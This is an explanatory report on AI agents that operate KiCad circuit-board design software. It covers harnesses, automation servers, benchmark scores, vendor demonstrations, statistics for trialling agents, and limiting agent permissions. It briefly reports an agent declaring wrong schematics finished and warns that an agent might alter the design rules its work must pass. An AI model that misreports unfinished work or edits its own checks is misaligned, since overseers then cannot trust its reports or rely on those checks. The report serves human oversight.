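# AI agents that operate circuit-board design tools: reliability, human approval and control of manufacturing orders

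## What an agent does when it designs a circuit board

A printed circuit board (PCB) holds a device's electronic components and connects them with copper. Engineers design these boards with electronic design automation (EDA) software. KiCad, a free and open-source example, has one editor for the circuit diagram and another for the physical board.

By late 2026, AI agents were operating circuit-board design software. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes models that take a device from an idea to a working prototype. A little over a year earlier, the company's models could not reliably lay out a board. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published the same month, describes engineers using its models for circuit boards, mechanical parts and simulation. The agents follow much the same steps as a human engineer.

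### Agents, harnesses and automation servers

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. *PCBRouteAgent* (2026), a study of agents that draw copper connections, finds this pattern across hardware design. The agent proposes an action, then chooses its next step from the evidence a design tool returns.

A model can open files and start programs only through a harness, the program around it that provides tools, instructions, permissions and memory. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) had an agent design a circuit board with a satellite-navigation antenna on it, using Claude Fable 5 as the model and Claude Code, Anthropic's environment for coding agents, as the harness. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the harness also supplied two short documents,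 written by agents in previous sessions, on how to script the simulation programs. The harness and the tools determine what the model is permitted to do, so a model that is harmless in one set-up can be able to spend money in another.

An agent can work with KiCad by writing scripts, editing the design files as text, or using an automation server, a program that offers KiCad's functions as callable tools. Most such servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software. Glama's *mcp-server-kicad* describes a server with 109 tools, for tasks ranging from placing a component to exporting manufacturing files.

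Suppose an agent wants to cover the back of a small board with copper connected to ground. Leaving out some routine metadata, the harness sends the server this request:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_copper_zone",
    "arguments": {
      "net_name": "GND",
      "layer": "B.Cu",
      "clearance": 0.3,
      "corners": [
        {"x": 0, "y": 0}, {"x": 40, "y": 0},
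        {"x": 40, "y": 25}, {"x": 0, "y": 25}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The server writes the outline into the board file and returns a result, abbreviated here:

```json
{
  "structuredContent": {"net": "GND", "layer": "B.Cu", "clearance_mm": 0.3},
  "isError": false
}
```

According to the tool's description, the new zone is only an outline, and a second tool, `fill_zones`, works out where the copper can go. So the agent calls `fill_zones`, and then `run_drc` to check whether the new copper comes too close to anything. If the agent had outlined the zone with only two corners, when a zone needs at least three, the result should have had `isError` set to true and a message explaining the fault. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 specification, recommends passing such messages to the model so it can correct itself and try again. It also recommends that a person always be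 able to refuse a call.

### One board from request to delivery

The example throughout is a small thermometer board. It has two copper layers, front and back, and takes 5 volts from a USB-C socket. A linear regulator lowers this to 3.3 volts for a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) and a temperature sensor. A beginner could design this board, but the design could still have several faults that no automatic check will find.

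The work starts from requirements for the board's size, measurement accuracy, cost and place of use. Traditionally an engineer agrees these with whoever wants the device. An agent reads them in its prompt and may write them up as a specification. Heinrichs and colleagues fixed the number of layers, the maximum outline, the supply voltage and the two distributors that had to stock every part. They also listed the criteria that had to be met before the agent could stop. Svensson (2026), in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, asked for a synthesizer module in one paragraph and settled the remaining requirements in conversation. Both approaches can work, but a forgotten requirement is hard to catch because later checks have no record of it to compare the board with. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) reports only one work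 in which a language model checked a design against its specification, and describes human validation as still necessary.

The agent next chooses the parts. It reads distributors' stock lists and manufacturers' datasheets, which give a component's limits, dimensions and example wiring, and changes the parts list. People do the same by hand. *Designing and assembling my first PCB* (2026), a hobbyist's account, describes copying a connection diagram from a sensor's datasheet into KiCad. On the thermometer board, the regulator needs the most care. It turns the surplus voltage into heat at a rate of (5 − 3.3) volts times the current, so 200 milliamps produces 0.34 watts and 500 milliamps 0.85 watts. The datasheet shows how much heat the chosen package can shed.

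Agents can read datasheets carefully. Heinrichs and colleagues' agent noticed halfway through the design that its circuit exceeded a transistor's 2.25-volt limit, and it redesigned that part of the circuit without being asked. But datasheets have gaps, so Svensson measured the components after they arrived to look for anything left out, and the board needed a small revision before it was ordered.

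The agent then draws the schematic, which shows which component pins connect to which, but not where the components sit on the board. Each component appears as a symbol with pins. A set of pins that must be electrically connected is a net, and the list of all nets is the netlist. The thermometer board has nets for 5 volts, 3.3 volts and ground, for the data lines between sensor and microcontroller, and for two USB-C pins named CC1 and CC2. Each CC pin needs a 5.1-kilohm resistor to ground, or a charger with a USB-C socket will not switch on its 5 volts. In a sample session from the vendor Copperhead, *Cursor for circuit boards*, the agent lists the 41 nets of an existing board, finds no USB power net and no CC nets, and adds a socket with both resistors.

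An engineer would draw the schematic with a mouse and arrange it so that colleagues can follow it, but an agent may not. The first schematic in Heinrichs and colleagues' project was complete, but it had every part on a regular grid and used named labels at the pins instead of drawn wires. The engineer could not usefully review it and asked for a conventional drawing. The agent rebuilt it, then compared the old and new netlists to check that the circuit had not changed.

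An electrical rule check (ERC) searches the schematic for faults such as unconnected pins or two outputs tied together. The agent runs the check, reads the violations and edits the schematic until none remain. On the thermometer board, the check would detect an unconnected ground pin on the sensor, but not a 51-kilohm resistor in place of a 5.1-kilohm one, because every pin would still be connected.

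Every symbol also needs a footprint, the pattern of copper pads that the component is soldered to. The agent reads the dimensions in the datasheet, picks or draws a matching footprint and records the choice in the schematic. The *Introduction* to KiCad's manual explains that the netlist links each symbol pin to a pad. If the agent picks a footprint for a slightly wider version of the sensor, the schematic and the board can both pass the software's checks, but the part will not fit. Careful designers compare the footprint with the manufacturer's drawing, and some print the board on paper at full size and lay the parts on it.

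Once the netlist is in the board editor, the agent starts the layout, which means placing the components and then routing the copper between them. A person places parts by dragging them on screen and drawing on experience, whereas the agent reads the board outline, the netlist and the size of each part, and changes positions and rotations. The USB-C socket has to sit at the edge, and the regulator's capacitors belong next to its pins. The temperature sensor should be far from the regulator, or it will measure the regulator's heat instead of the room's. Some placement faults affect only the user. Svensson's module worked, but Claude had packed its knobs so tightly that Svensson called the ergonomics terrible.

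Routing means drawing copper traces that join all the pads of each net and keep different nets apart. A trace can change layers through a via, a plated hole in the board. *PCBWORLD* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for routing agents and describes how an engineer routes a board. The engineer looks at the board, judges where the next connection can run, draws it with the editor's own routing functions, and looks again. An agent in this environment works the same way. One action extends a trace to a chosen point, and a setting determines whether KiCad pushes other traces aside or goes around them. The agent sees the changed board after every step. Agents and engineers can also use an autorouter, a program that searches for routes and draws the connections automatically under given design rules.

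A design rule check (DRC) then examines the layout for faults such as copper too close together or nets left unconnected. Song and colleagues count 38 separate checks in the version they used, and a single violation can make an otherwise good board unfit for fabrication. The agent reads the violations and moves traces or parts until none remain. Factories differ in how fine a detail they can produce, so the result depends on which rules are loaded. Heinrichs and colleagues' agent used the intended manufacturer's rules. The check does not calculate temperatures, so a thermometer board will pass even with its sensor right beside the regulator, which gives off heat.

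The agent exports the release package, the frozen set of files for the manufacturer, from the finished layout. The package contains one file for each copper layer, usually in a format called Gerber, as well as drill files, a parts list and a placement list with the position of each component for the assembly machine. People export the same files from KiCad's menus and check them in a viewer before sending them. Kellner's *KiCad 10 Step-by-Step Guide*, a tutorial from a board manufacturer, ends at this point.

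Somebody then places the order. Svensson uploaded the files to the website of JLCPCB, a board manufacturer. The minimum order was five boards, which arrived about a week later, and the whole project cost around $200. An agent with access to such a website and a means of payment could also place the order. It would read the quote, choose the board's material and thickness, and pay with its owner's money.

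The factory mounts the components by machine, or the buyer solders them by hand. Svensson soldered by hand, following Claude's step-by-step guide, and burned out a resistor during an early test because the multimeter was on the wrong setting, but the resistor was repairable. Staff at Diode Computers, a company that designs and makes circuit boards, likewise assembled three devices under the direction of Claude Fable 5.2, which had designed them, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026).

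At the first power-up, a person connects the supply, measures the voltages and loads the firmware, the software that runs on the microcontroller. On the thermometer board, the person first measures the 3.3-volt net, then compares the sensor's reading with that of an ordinary thermometer. The agent may have written the firmware and can help find faults, but it can work only from what the person reports or what the board sends over USB. Svensson had set aside a weekend for repairs but did not need it.

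### What can be undone, and what cannot

The work leading up to the release package resembles programming. The design consists of files, which anyone with an earlier copy can restore, and the checks run in seconds or minutes. Heinrichs and colleagues' agent could simulate and change its circuit hundreds of times because each simulation took two to three seconds.

A board-design agent works much like a software agent until the board is ordered. A software agent can usually run its program, see it fail and repair it within a minute, but a board agent cannot run the board. Claude spent about thirty minutes designing Svensson's module, including its software, and the boards took about a week to arrive, so the wait for a physical test was hundreds of times as long as the design work. A design fault that passes every check and reaches the manufactured board is called an escape. Correcting it may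 require a respin, which means paying and waiting for another manufacturing run. Worse, an escape may go unnoticed in bench tests. The thermometer board, for example, might run well on an open desk for an hour but overheat in a closed plastic case in summer. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) points out that a quick prototype can do without much of this caution, while a production board normally has to pass stringent testing and validation by several independent engineers.

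| | Steps | What undoing them takes |
|---|---|---|
| Freely undone | Requirements, choice of parts, schematic, footprints, placement, routing, export of the release package | An earlier copy of the files, restored in seconds |
| Undone at a cost | Buying parts, placing the order, soldering | Returns, or a cancellation if production has not begun; otherwise repair by hand or a respin |
| Not undoable | Sending a confidential design to an outside firm, a power-up that destroys the equipment attached to the board, a failure in a user's hands | No remedy restores the earlier state |

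The first row is true only if the earlier copy exists. KiCad's manual warns that older versions of the program can't open a design once it has been saved in a new major version, and advises making a backup first. An agent that upgrades a project while doing another task can therefore prevent a colleague who still has the old version from opening it.

Which row a step falls in also depends on the set-up. Exporting the release package is harmless while the files stay on the engineer's computer. If the same agent can also upload the files and pay, two more tool calls take the agent from the first row to the second, and possibly to the third.

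Anyone who sets up such an agent, or has to judge whether its work may be manufactured, therefore needs to know how reliable the agent is on boards of this kind, at which points the work must stop until a named person approves it, and how to trace every change to its cause and reverse it while doing so is still cheap.

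## How reliable the boards designed by agents are

Scores published in 2026 for agents that design circuits or whole boards range from 0% to more than 80%. The tests involve very different tasks, and models improved so quickly that a result from May is a poor guide to an agent used in December. A few physical prototypes also exist, and the best known come from the company that sells the model.

### Whole boards: EDA Bench

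*EDA Bench* (2026) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. An agent must rebuild 35 boards from public open-hardware projects, ranging from a small USB-C adapter to large carrier boards for computer modules. The agent receives a written prompt and an environment with KiCad, a circuit simulator and internet access, and must save a complete KiCad project in a given folder. The environment does not contain the original design, but the agent might find it online.

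Marks depend on how the board would behave at its connectors. The grading program uses the layout file to work out which pads the copper joins, and matches the board's connectors to the inputs and outputs that the task requires. It then applies test signals to those connectors in ngspice, an open-source circuit simulator, and measures the response. A board earns a provisional mark between 0 and 1 for correct connectors, continuous copper, simulated behaviour and some checks that depend on the type of board. The agent does not lose marks just for choosing different parts and routes from the original designer's.

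EDA Bench then caps the score of a board that has certain faults, however good the rest of the board is. Suppose an agent rebuilt the thermometer board with every connection right, except that the 5-volt pad of the USB-C socket led nowhere. Counting correct connections would give this board a high score, but it would never switch on. The cap applies to isolated connector pads like this one, and to short circuits, swapped connector pins, missing chips and traces too thin to manufacture.

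The benchmark's developers used control boards to test whether the grading program can distinguish good boards from bad ones. All 35 original designs scored 1.0. The developers then made copies without the working circuitry, or without the outside connections if a board had no such circuitry, and none scored above 0.15. Another 162 copies with other deliberate damage, such as a missing board outline or a signal pad tied to ground, also lost points as intended. Harmless changes had little effect. A USB-C board with renamed connectors still scored 1.0, and one with plausible changes to its trace widths scored at least 0.85.

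These controls show that the program accepts the original designs and rejects seriously damaged versions of them. They do not include a board that an engineer designed from scratch using the agent's prompt, so they do not show how many marks a competent engineer would lose on the same task.

The developers graded six combinations of model and harness in May 2026. Codex CLI is OpenAI's harness for coding agents, and Pi is another harness. The reasoning setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. A project counts as readable if the grading program can open and evaluate it.

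| Model and reasoning setting | Harness | Overall score | Readable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | Codex CLI | 1.24% | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | Codex CLI | 2.79% | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, high | Codex CLI | 2.93% | 11 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | Codex CLI | 4.58% | 21 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | Pi | 1.13% | 1 of 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | Pi | 0% | 0 of 35 |

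At the medium setting, GPT-5.5 produced a readable project for every task but failed nearly all the functional checks. That a project opens in KiCad and looks like a circuit board is very weak evidence that the board would work. The agents often placed the right connectors with plausible labels but left pads unconnected, split a net into separate pieces of copper, or attached signals to the wrong pins. Some boards lacked a chip that the circuit needed, or had the chip but didn't connect it to power. KiCad's checks can find a split net, but they will miss a swapped pin if the schematic contains the same mistake.

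The overall score is a weighted average in which a very easy board counts once and an extremely difficult one five times. The 11 boards in the three easiest classes make up only about 16% of the total weight, so an agent that rebuilt all of them perfectly and failed at everything else would score about 16%. A low overall score therefore does not by itself mean that an agent fails on simple boards.

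GPT-5.5, run at its extra-high setting, scored poorly at every difficulty level. It averaged 13.75% on medium boards, which include small controller boards like the thermometer, 7.08% on hard boards and 2% on extreme ones. Subtracting these groups from the published totals leaves roughly 0.1 of a possible 7 points for the seven easiest boards. Each task was run only once, so that low score could be partly bad luck, but it provides no evidence that the agent was safe on easy work.

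The developers repeated the tasks without web access, using GPT-5.5 and two older OpenAI models in six configurations, and no run produced a readable project. They conclude that these agents, with the standard prompts, relied on finding public designs. If an engineer wants a new device, there is no public design for the agent to find, so the scores with web access may overstate how well agents do original work.

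The scores are for agents from May 2026, so 4.58% should not be read as an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The tasks, reference designs and grading program are all public, so a team can run a current agent on them. The team would have to keep the agent from accessing the published answers, which are on the same website as the tasks.

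### Circuits without a layout

Models score much higher on EEBench, another benchmark, which has 13 tasks in analogue and digital circuit design and judges the circuits by simulation. Posch reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, in September 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 5 but at lower cost and in less time. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reportedly scored 83.9% on the leaderboard. If that score has a similar margin of error, the two ranges overlap, and the order of the models could be due to chance.

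According to Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026), technical performance makes up 65% of an EEBench score, and the remaining 35% depends on how cheap the parts are compared with a reference list. A total of 69.3% could come from a technical score of 53% with full marks for cost, or from a technical score of 80% with half marks for cost. Readers therefore need the separate technical score to judge whether the circuits work.

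The makers of atopile run the EEBench benchmark. Their product lets people and agents describe a circuit in code, then creates a board from it in KiCad. One of the benchmark's findings is that models know more electronics than they can show through ordinary design software. Quilter, which sells a different layout tool, points out that this finding favors atopile. Atopile discloses its interest, and the finding may well be right, but a team that uses another tool should not expect the same score.

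The results of EDA Bench and EEBench differ so widely for at least four reasons. First, EDA Bench requires a complete board with routed copper, while EEBench stops at the circuit, and its developers state that it does not yet test layout, manufacture or first power-up. Second, the EDA Bench agents had to produce KiCad files with general-purpose harnesses, whereas atopile built EEBench around a code interface meant for agents. Third, a single broken connection can cap the score in EDA Bench, while an EEBench design can earn a good part of its marks for low cost. Fourth, the best EDA Bench result is from GPT-5.5 in May, and the EEBench results above are from newer models. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributes, but running GPT-6 Astra on EDA Bench would at least separate the effect of the model from the rest.

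Leaving out the layout does not guarantee a high score. HWE-Bench, which *EDA Bench* lists among related tests, asks models to draw a schematic from functional requirements and a set of datasheets. A program checks the result against electrical rules and then simulates it. In March 2026 the best model passed 8.15% overall. (A separate benchmark with the same name tests the repair of hardware bugs.)

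The way an agent operates the software can also limit it. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested a computer-use agent, which works through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, on 25 schematic tasks in KiCad. The agent ran out of permitted steps in 16 tasks and declared the other 9 finished, but 5 of those 9 schematics were wrong. The 4 successes all involved changing a single component in an existing schematic, and the agent failed all 16 tasks that required a new schematic. Most of the errors were in planning the work or in reading and navigating the screen. An agent that edits the files directly or uses an automation server avoids some of those problems, but its own report that a board is finished still needs checking.

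### Demonstrations and working prototypes

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026 with a video of the model laying out a board in KiCad. The model started from a finished schematic, placed the components and routed the copper. The run took 2 minutes and 54 seconds, shortened to 15 seconds in the video. OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB". It also reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, but it published no score for circuit-board design.

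The video is good evidence that a model can now quickly complete a whole board layout in KiCad. But it shows only one run, chosen by the seller, and ends before the board could be tested. Quilter objects to the word "manufacturable" for this reason, since a factory can make any board whose files meet its rules, even if the board doesn't work.

Users on the KiCad forum had similar doubts. One of them, who works with language models and automation servers, called the models "moderately good at PCB design but still very bad with high frequency signals". The same user thought them "not great" on very dense boards and on chips with a grid of contacts underneath. Others argued that routing is easier than placement. Ordinary autorouters have handled well-placed boards for thirty years, they said, but placing the components requires an understanding of the circuit. These are opinions from people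 with practical experience, who gave no counts of boards or failures.

Quilter argues that language models are badly suited to layout. A model does not calculate how the circuit will behave when it generates a board file, so it has to call a simulator, interpret the result and turn it into a change in the geometry. Quilter considers the last step a particular weakness and cites GeoGramBench, a test of geometric reasoning in which all 19 models tested, including those built for reasoning, scored below 50% on the hardest level.

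This argument favours Quilter's own business, because its product uses a different technique. It is also weaker than the company's criticism of the video, because Quilter accepts that models could call simulators as they already call other programs. Heinrichs and colleagues' agent had called simulators hundreds of times while designing its antenna circuit. Quilter's best evidence for its own approach is an eight-layer computer board that needed no respin. The company admits that this evidence is also self-published, but it offers the design files for inspection.

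Two months later, Anthropic reported results that included physical devices. Claude Fable 5.2 designed a speakerphone, a hub for a voice assistant and a handheld virtual pet, and Anthropic reports that all three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. The speakerphone request was for a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C and has microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna formed from the board's own copper. According to *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (Rhodes, 2026), Claude produced specifications, schematics, the layout, a printable case, firmware and a parts list from that request.

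These boards are harder to design than the thermometer. USB and Ethernet send data over pairs of traces that need controlled spacing and similar lengths, or the signals arrive distorted or at different times. On the hub, Claude routed these pairs first, one at a time. On the speakerphone, EconoTimes reports, it found that the traces around a chip were too crowded, so it moved some signals to other pins that could do the same job, which made the routing easier and freed space on the board. An autorouter that takes the netlist as fixed cannot move signals to different pins.

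Earlier Claude models put supporting parts too far from their chips and sometimes turned connectors the wrong way round. Fable 5 scored 25% on PCB Gym, Anthropic's internal test of placement and routing, and Fable 5.2 scored 69%. This large gain within one family of models weakens any argument that language models cannot handle layout geometry. But 69% could mean that the model completed about two-thirds of the boards, or that it earned about two-thirds of the marks on a typical board and completed few boards. A buyer would need to know which before relying on the score.

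Rhodes also reports that, according to Anthropic, the speakerphone has worked through weeks of use, but the company does not know how well the devices will work over a longer period or whether they would pass commercial certification. Certification usually includes measuring the radio interference a device emits, which can exceed the limit even when the board appears to work perfectly on a desk.

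Three successes are too few to give a useful success rate. An agent that gets half of its boards right would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight, and three good boards are more likely if someone picks them from a larger number of attempts. "No fixes to the circuitry" is also a narrower claim than "no fixes", since it does not rule out changes to the firmware or the case.

Diode Computers, which assembled the devices, had worked with Anthropic for over a year, so it is not an outside tester. Asnaghi, Khazan and colleagues, from the two companies, describe the early work, which trained Claude on simple tasks such as working out from a datasheet which other parts a chip needs. In Diode's account of the partnership, Ur Rehman describes the aim as building the right tools and guardrails around the model. A team without those tools or Diode's experienced engineers to notice when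 something looks odd may get worse results from the same model. Outside the partnership, Svensson had Fable 5.2 design a synthesizer module, but a single hobby project is little evidence of how often such designs succeed.

Given the physical evidence, the best agents of November 2026 can probably design moderately complex prototypes that sometimes work on the first build. EDA Bench's scores from May are too old to contradict this. Neither the physical evidence nor the benchmark gives a failure rate for a particular team's boards, so the team has to measure that rate itself.

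### Testing an agent on past boards

Boards that a team has already built make the best test material, because the team knows both that the designs can work and what went wrong with the early versions. The selection should resemble the work planned for the agent and include a few boards that needed a respin. For each board, the agent should get the requirements as they stood at the start of the original project. If somebody later added "keep the sensor away from the regulator" because the first version measured the wrong temperature, that line has to be removed. Otherwise the test will not show whether the agent would have made the same mistake.

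The agent must not have access to the finished designs. EDA Bench's results without web access show how heavily an agent can depend on finding an existing design, and it could find one even more easily in a company's shared folders. The team should leave out any board whose files are on the public web, or block web access and supply the datasheets directly. Each run should also start without notes from earlier runs on the same board.

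The rest of the set-up should match the one planned for real work, including the model version, harness, tools and manufacturer's rules. In EDA Bench, the number of readable projects from GPT-5.5 ranged from 11 to 35 when only its reasoning setting was changed. Engineers may answer the agent's questions during the trial if they would do so in practice, but they should record every answer so that boards that needed many hints can be distinguished from those that needed none.

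Agents do not produce the same design every time, so one run per board is too few. Three runs per board will catch some lucky passes but not all, because an agent that gets a board right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. The EDA Bench developers estimate that running all 35 boards with GPT-5.5 at its highest setting costs about $183 in computing, or a little over $5 per board. At that price, three runs on each of 20 boards would cost around $310, far less than the engineers' time needed to judge the 60 designs.

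The team has to define a pass before the first run, or it will be tempted to forgive faults in a design that looks impressive. A strict and practical definition is that the factory could build the board from the release package unchanged, and the board would meet its requirements. The agent's thermometer board could therefore use a different regulator from the original, as long as it can supply the current and shed the heat. A missing resistor on a USB-C pin would be a failure, even though an engineer could add it in a minute, because the trial is meant to show what happens when nobody notices the mistake.

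An engineer will have to judge most boards from the design files, and engineers miss faults too. EDA Bench's controls suggest a way to check the reviewer. A colleague mixes the original board and a deliberately damaged copy in with the agent's designs, without telling the reviewer which is which. If the reviewer passes the damaged copy, their approval of the agent's designs is weaker evidence that those designs work. If the reviewer fails the original, the standard is too strict or the requirements are unclear. The team should also manufacture two or three of the designs that passed, since testing them will reveal some faults that no reviewer can see in the files.

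Evaluations should count the failures an agent reports separately from the faulty boards it presents as finished. When an agent gives up or asks for help, the team loses some time. When it presents a faulty board as finished, the team may lose a manufacturing run unless later checks catch the fault. An agent that fails often but reports it can therefore be more useful than one that fails rarely but never does.

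Suppose the agent designs ten different boards and nine pass. The natural conclusion is that it succeeds 90% of the time, but ten boards cannot support so exact a figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The method behind it produces a range containing the true rate in at least 95% of such trials. For nine passes in ten, the lower end is the rate p at which nine or more passes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

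10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.555

The upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer passes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.997

So the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. For a team that orders 20 new designs a year, this is the difference between about nine faulty designs and practically none. The range narrows slowly as the number of boards grows:

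| Passes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

If an agent passes on nine boards out of ten, the team can reasonably conclude that it gets more than half of such boards right. An agent as weak as the ones in EDA Bench would almost never achieve that result. This may be enough for prototypes that cost $50 and harm nobody if they fail, but it doesn't justify dropping the engineer's review, because the result is still consistent with a failure rate of one board in three.

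The calculation assumes ten separate boards. Ten runs on one board measure how consistently the agent handles that board, and they could all succeed because its circuit is a common one. A team that runs each of ten boards three times can count the boards that passed all three times and use that number out of ten, but it should not enter 30 runs into the table. The interval also covers only boards like those in the trial, so nine good sensor boards are no evidence about a motor controller that carries 20 amps.

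A change of model or harness calls for a new trial on the same boards, but small differences between the results are weak evidence that reliability has changed. For example, the old model might pass nine of ten boards and the new one seven. If the two were equally reliable and passed 16 of 20 between them, a split at least this uneven would still occur 58% of the time. It is more informative to find out why the models' results differed on particular boards.

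Even if an agent succeeds on every board in a trial, a considerable risk of failure remains. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one board in twenty, a team would need to see it succeed on 59 different boards without a failure. Few teams have that many suitable designs in their archives, so most will have to limit what the agent can do on its own and rely on later checks to catch its faults.

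## Connecting an agent to KiCad and limiting what it may do

The limits a team can set on an agent depend on how the agent reaches KiCad. It can edit the design files as text, run KiCad's command-line program, call the older Python bindings, send requests to a running editor, or use the mouse and keyboard. Limiting one route is ineffective if the agent can still use another.

### Five routes into KiCad

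| Route | What the agent can change | Does KiCad check the change? | Does a person see it happen? | Must KiCad be open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files | Everything in the project, including schematic, rules and libraries | No, faults appear at the next load or check | No, only after a reload | No |
| Command-line program | Very little, since it mainly checks and exports | It runs ERC and DRC on request | No, it produces reports and files | No |
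| Older Python bindings | The board | No design check unless the script runs one | Not when a script works outside the editor | No |
| IPC API | The board in KiCad 10, and also the schematic in KiCad 11 | Only whether the request is valid | Yes, in the open editor | Yes in KiCad 10, optional in KiCad 11 |
| Mouse and keyboard | Anything a person could change | As it would for a person | Yes, if somebody watches the screen | Yes |

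KiCad stores schematics, boards and libraries as structured text, so an agent with a text editor can change any of them while KiCad is closed. PyPI's *KiCad Buddy* describes an automation server that edits schematics as text because KiCad 10 gives programs no other way to change them. Symbols and wire ends must sit on a 1.27-millimetre grid, or KiCad will not treat them as connected. If the temperature sensor's ground pin is at 100.33 mm and the agent ends the wire at 100.5 mm, the two seem to touch on screen but are not connected. An electrical rule check should find this fault.

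Text editing also goes wrong when a person has the same schematic open. KiCad keeps its own copy in memory, and if the person saves, that older copy overwrites the agent's work. KiCad Buddy warns the agent when the file is open, writes a backup before each edit and has a tool that makes the editor reload. Closing the schematic editor while the agent works is safer still.

Files can also be subtly malformed. Avinash1286 maintains *KiCAD MCP Server*, a separate version of a widely used automation server. According to its release notes, earlier versions wrote components into schematics without some identifiers that KiCad expects, and dragging or editing such a component could crash the program. The fault is now fixed, but an agent that writes schematic files directly could make a similar mistake.

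The command-line program, `kicad-cli`, works without the editor. Keeth's *KiCad 10.0 Reference Manual* describes it as a way to automate actions on schematics, boards, symbols and footprints. Agents mostly use it to run the rule checks, draw pictures of the board and export manufacturing files. It works from saved files, so if the agent moves the thermometer's sensor in the open editor and then runs `kicad-cli` without saving, the report will be based on the sensor's old position.

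The older Python bindings give a script direct access to the internals of the board editor. Their main advantage for automated testing is that they need no open window, as adamws points out in *Using the new KiCad IPC API in a CI environment*. But direct access can damage the program's internal state. Avinash1286's notes describe a bug where, after an agent deleted one item from a board, the next operation failed, even if it was read-only. The agent had to close and reopen the project to recover.

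A second bug was more dangerous because it produced no error. Saving a board could overwrite the project's net classes, which give groups of nets their own rules, such as wider traces for power. If the thermometer board lost its power class, the agent could draw the 5-volt trace as thin as a data line, and the design rule check would miss it because the width rule for power traces would be gone. The maintainers have fixed both bugs.

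KiCad developer Jon Evans confirmed in January 2026 that version 10 would keep these bindings, in a reply to PingPongun (2026) in *Few questions about API status in KiCad*. In March, he announced in *Python plugin developers* (Evans, 2026) that the developers had removed them from the code that will become KiCad 11. Any server that still uses them will need changes before its users upgrade to KiCad 11.

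Their replacement is the IPC API, an interface through which another program sends requests to KiCad. It is off by default, and a user has to enable it in KiCad's preferences. The person at the screen sees each trace appear and can undo the agent's edits, as the next section explains. According to KiCad's documentation, the program treats requests like any other user input and handles them one at a time. A request can therefore fail because the person is in the middle of something. The agent should retry, but it should first check whether the original attempt took effect, or it may add the same via twice.

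KiCad checks whether a request is valid, but not whether the resulting design is sound. For example, according to KiCad's documentation, the development code returns an error when a program tries to update a schematic item that does not exist. KiCad Buddy's tool for adding traces through this interface draws whatever segments the agent specifies, even across another net, so the agent has to run a design rule check afterwards.

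KiCad's *Version 10.0.0 Released* (2026) lists new schematic editor features, including grouping and pin table import, but the IPC API still has no schematic commands in that version. According to KiCad's *For Add-on Developers*, the API also can't export files in versions 9 and 10, and it needs a running copy of the graphical program. To meet that requirement on a server without a monitor, adamws started KiCad 9 on a virtual display.

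KiCad 11, which was still in development in early December 2026, will remove most of these restrictions. Programs will be able to start KiCad without a window, read and edit the schematic, and export files. The KiCad development documentation describes a function that updates the board from the schematic, with a dry run that reports the changes without making them. An agent could use the dry run to show an engineer which components an update would remove. Evans adds that the new version gives programs access to the design rules. The team should therefore review the agent's permissions before upgrading, because permissions that were adequate for KiCad 10 may let the agent change the rules its own work has to pass.

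One function in the IPC API needs particular care because it can start any KiCad command by name. According to KiCad's documentation, this may have unintended side effects, and the function is meant only for developers of the interface. The KiCad Buddy server still offers it to agents, with a searchable catalogue of 850 commands for KiCad 10. Two of the server's 62 tools run commands by name, so a team could set careful permissions for the other 60 and still leave almost the whole program open.

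Mouse and keyboard control gives an agent access to everything a person can reach, including the schematic editor and every dialog box, but it is the hardest route to limit. A harness can block a tool called `delete_component`, but it can't distinguish a click on the delete button from any other click. The agent may also be able to reach other windows, such as a browser logged in to a manufacturer's website. In Snorkel AI's test, the agent failed at every new schematic it attempted this way. If a team needs this route for a task that no other route covers, it should give the agent a virtual machine with only KiCad installed.

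For most teams with KiCad 10, the sensible choice is to use the IPC API for the board, text files for the schematic, and `kicad-cli` for checks and exports, as KiCad Buddy does.

### What the automation servers offer

An automation server presents these routes to the agent as a list of tools, and that list is the first place to set limits. Servers differ in how many tools they have, and even more in whether they separate harmless tools from risky ones.

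KiCAD-MCP-Server, by the developer mixelpixx, is among the largest. Claude Marketplaces' *KiCAD*, a directory entry from March 2026, lists 122 tools, and PolicyLayer's *KiCAD-MCP-Server MCP server*, a registry record from August 2026, lists 231. Growth this fast is a reason to specify which tools an agent may use rather than which it may not, because any tool added in an update would otherwise be available until somebody noticed it.

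PolicyLayer sorts the 231 tools into four classes:

| Class | Risk rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Low | List the nets, view the schematic, search for parts |
| Write | Medium | Move a component, draw a trace, set the design rules |
| Execute | High | Run the autorouter, run a rule check, export drill files |
| Destructive | Critical | Delete a component, clear the board outline |

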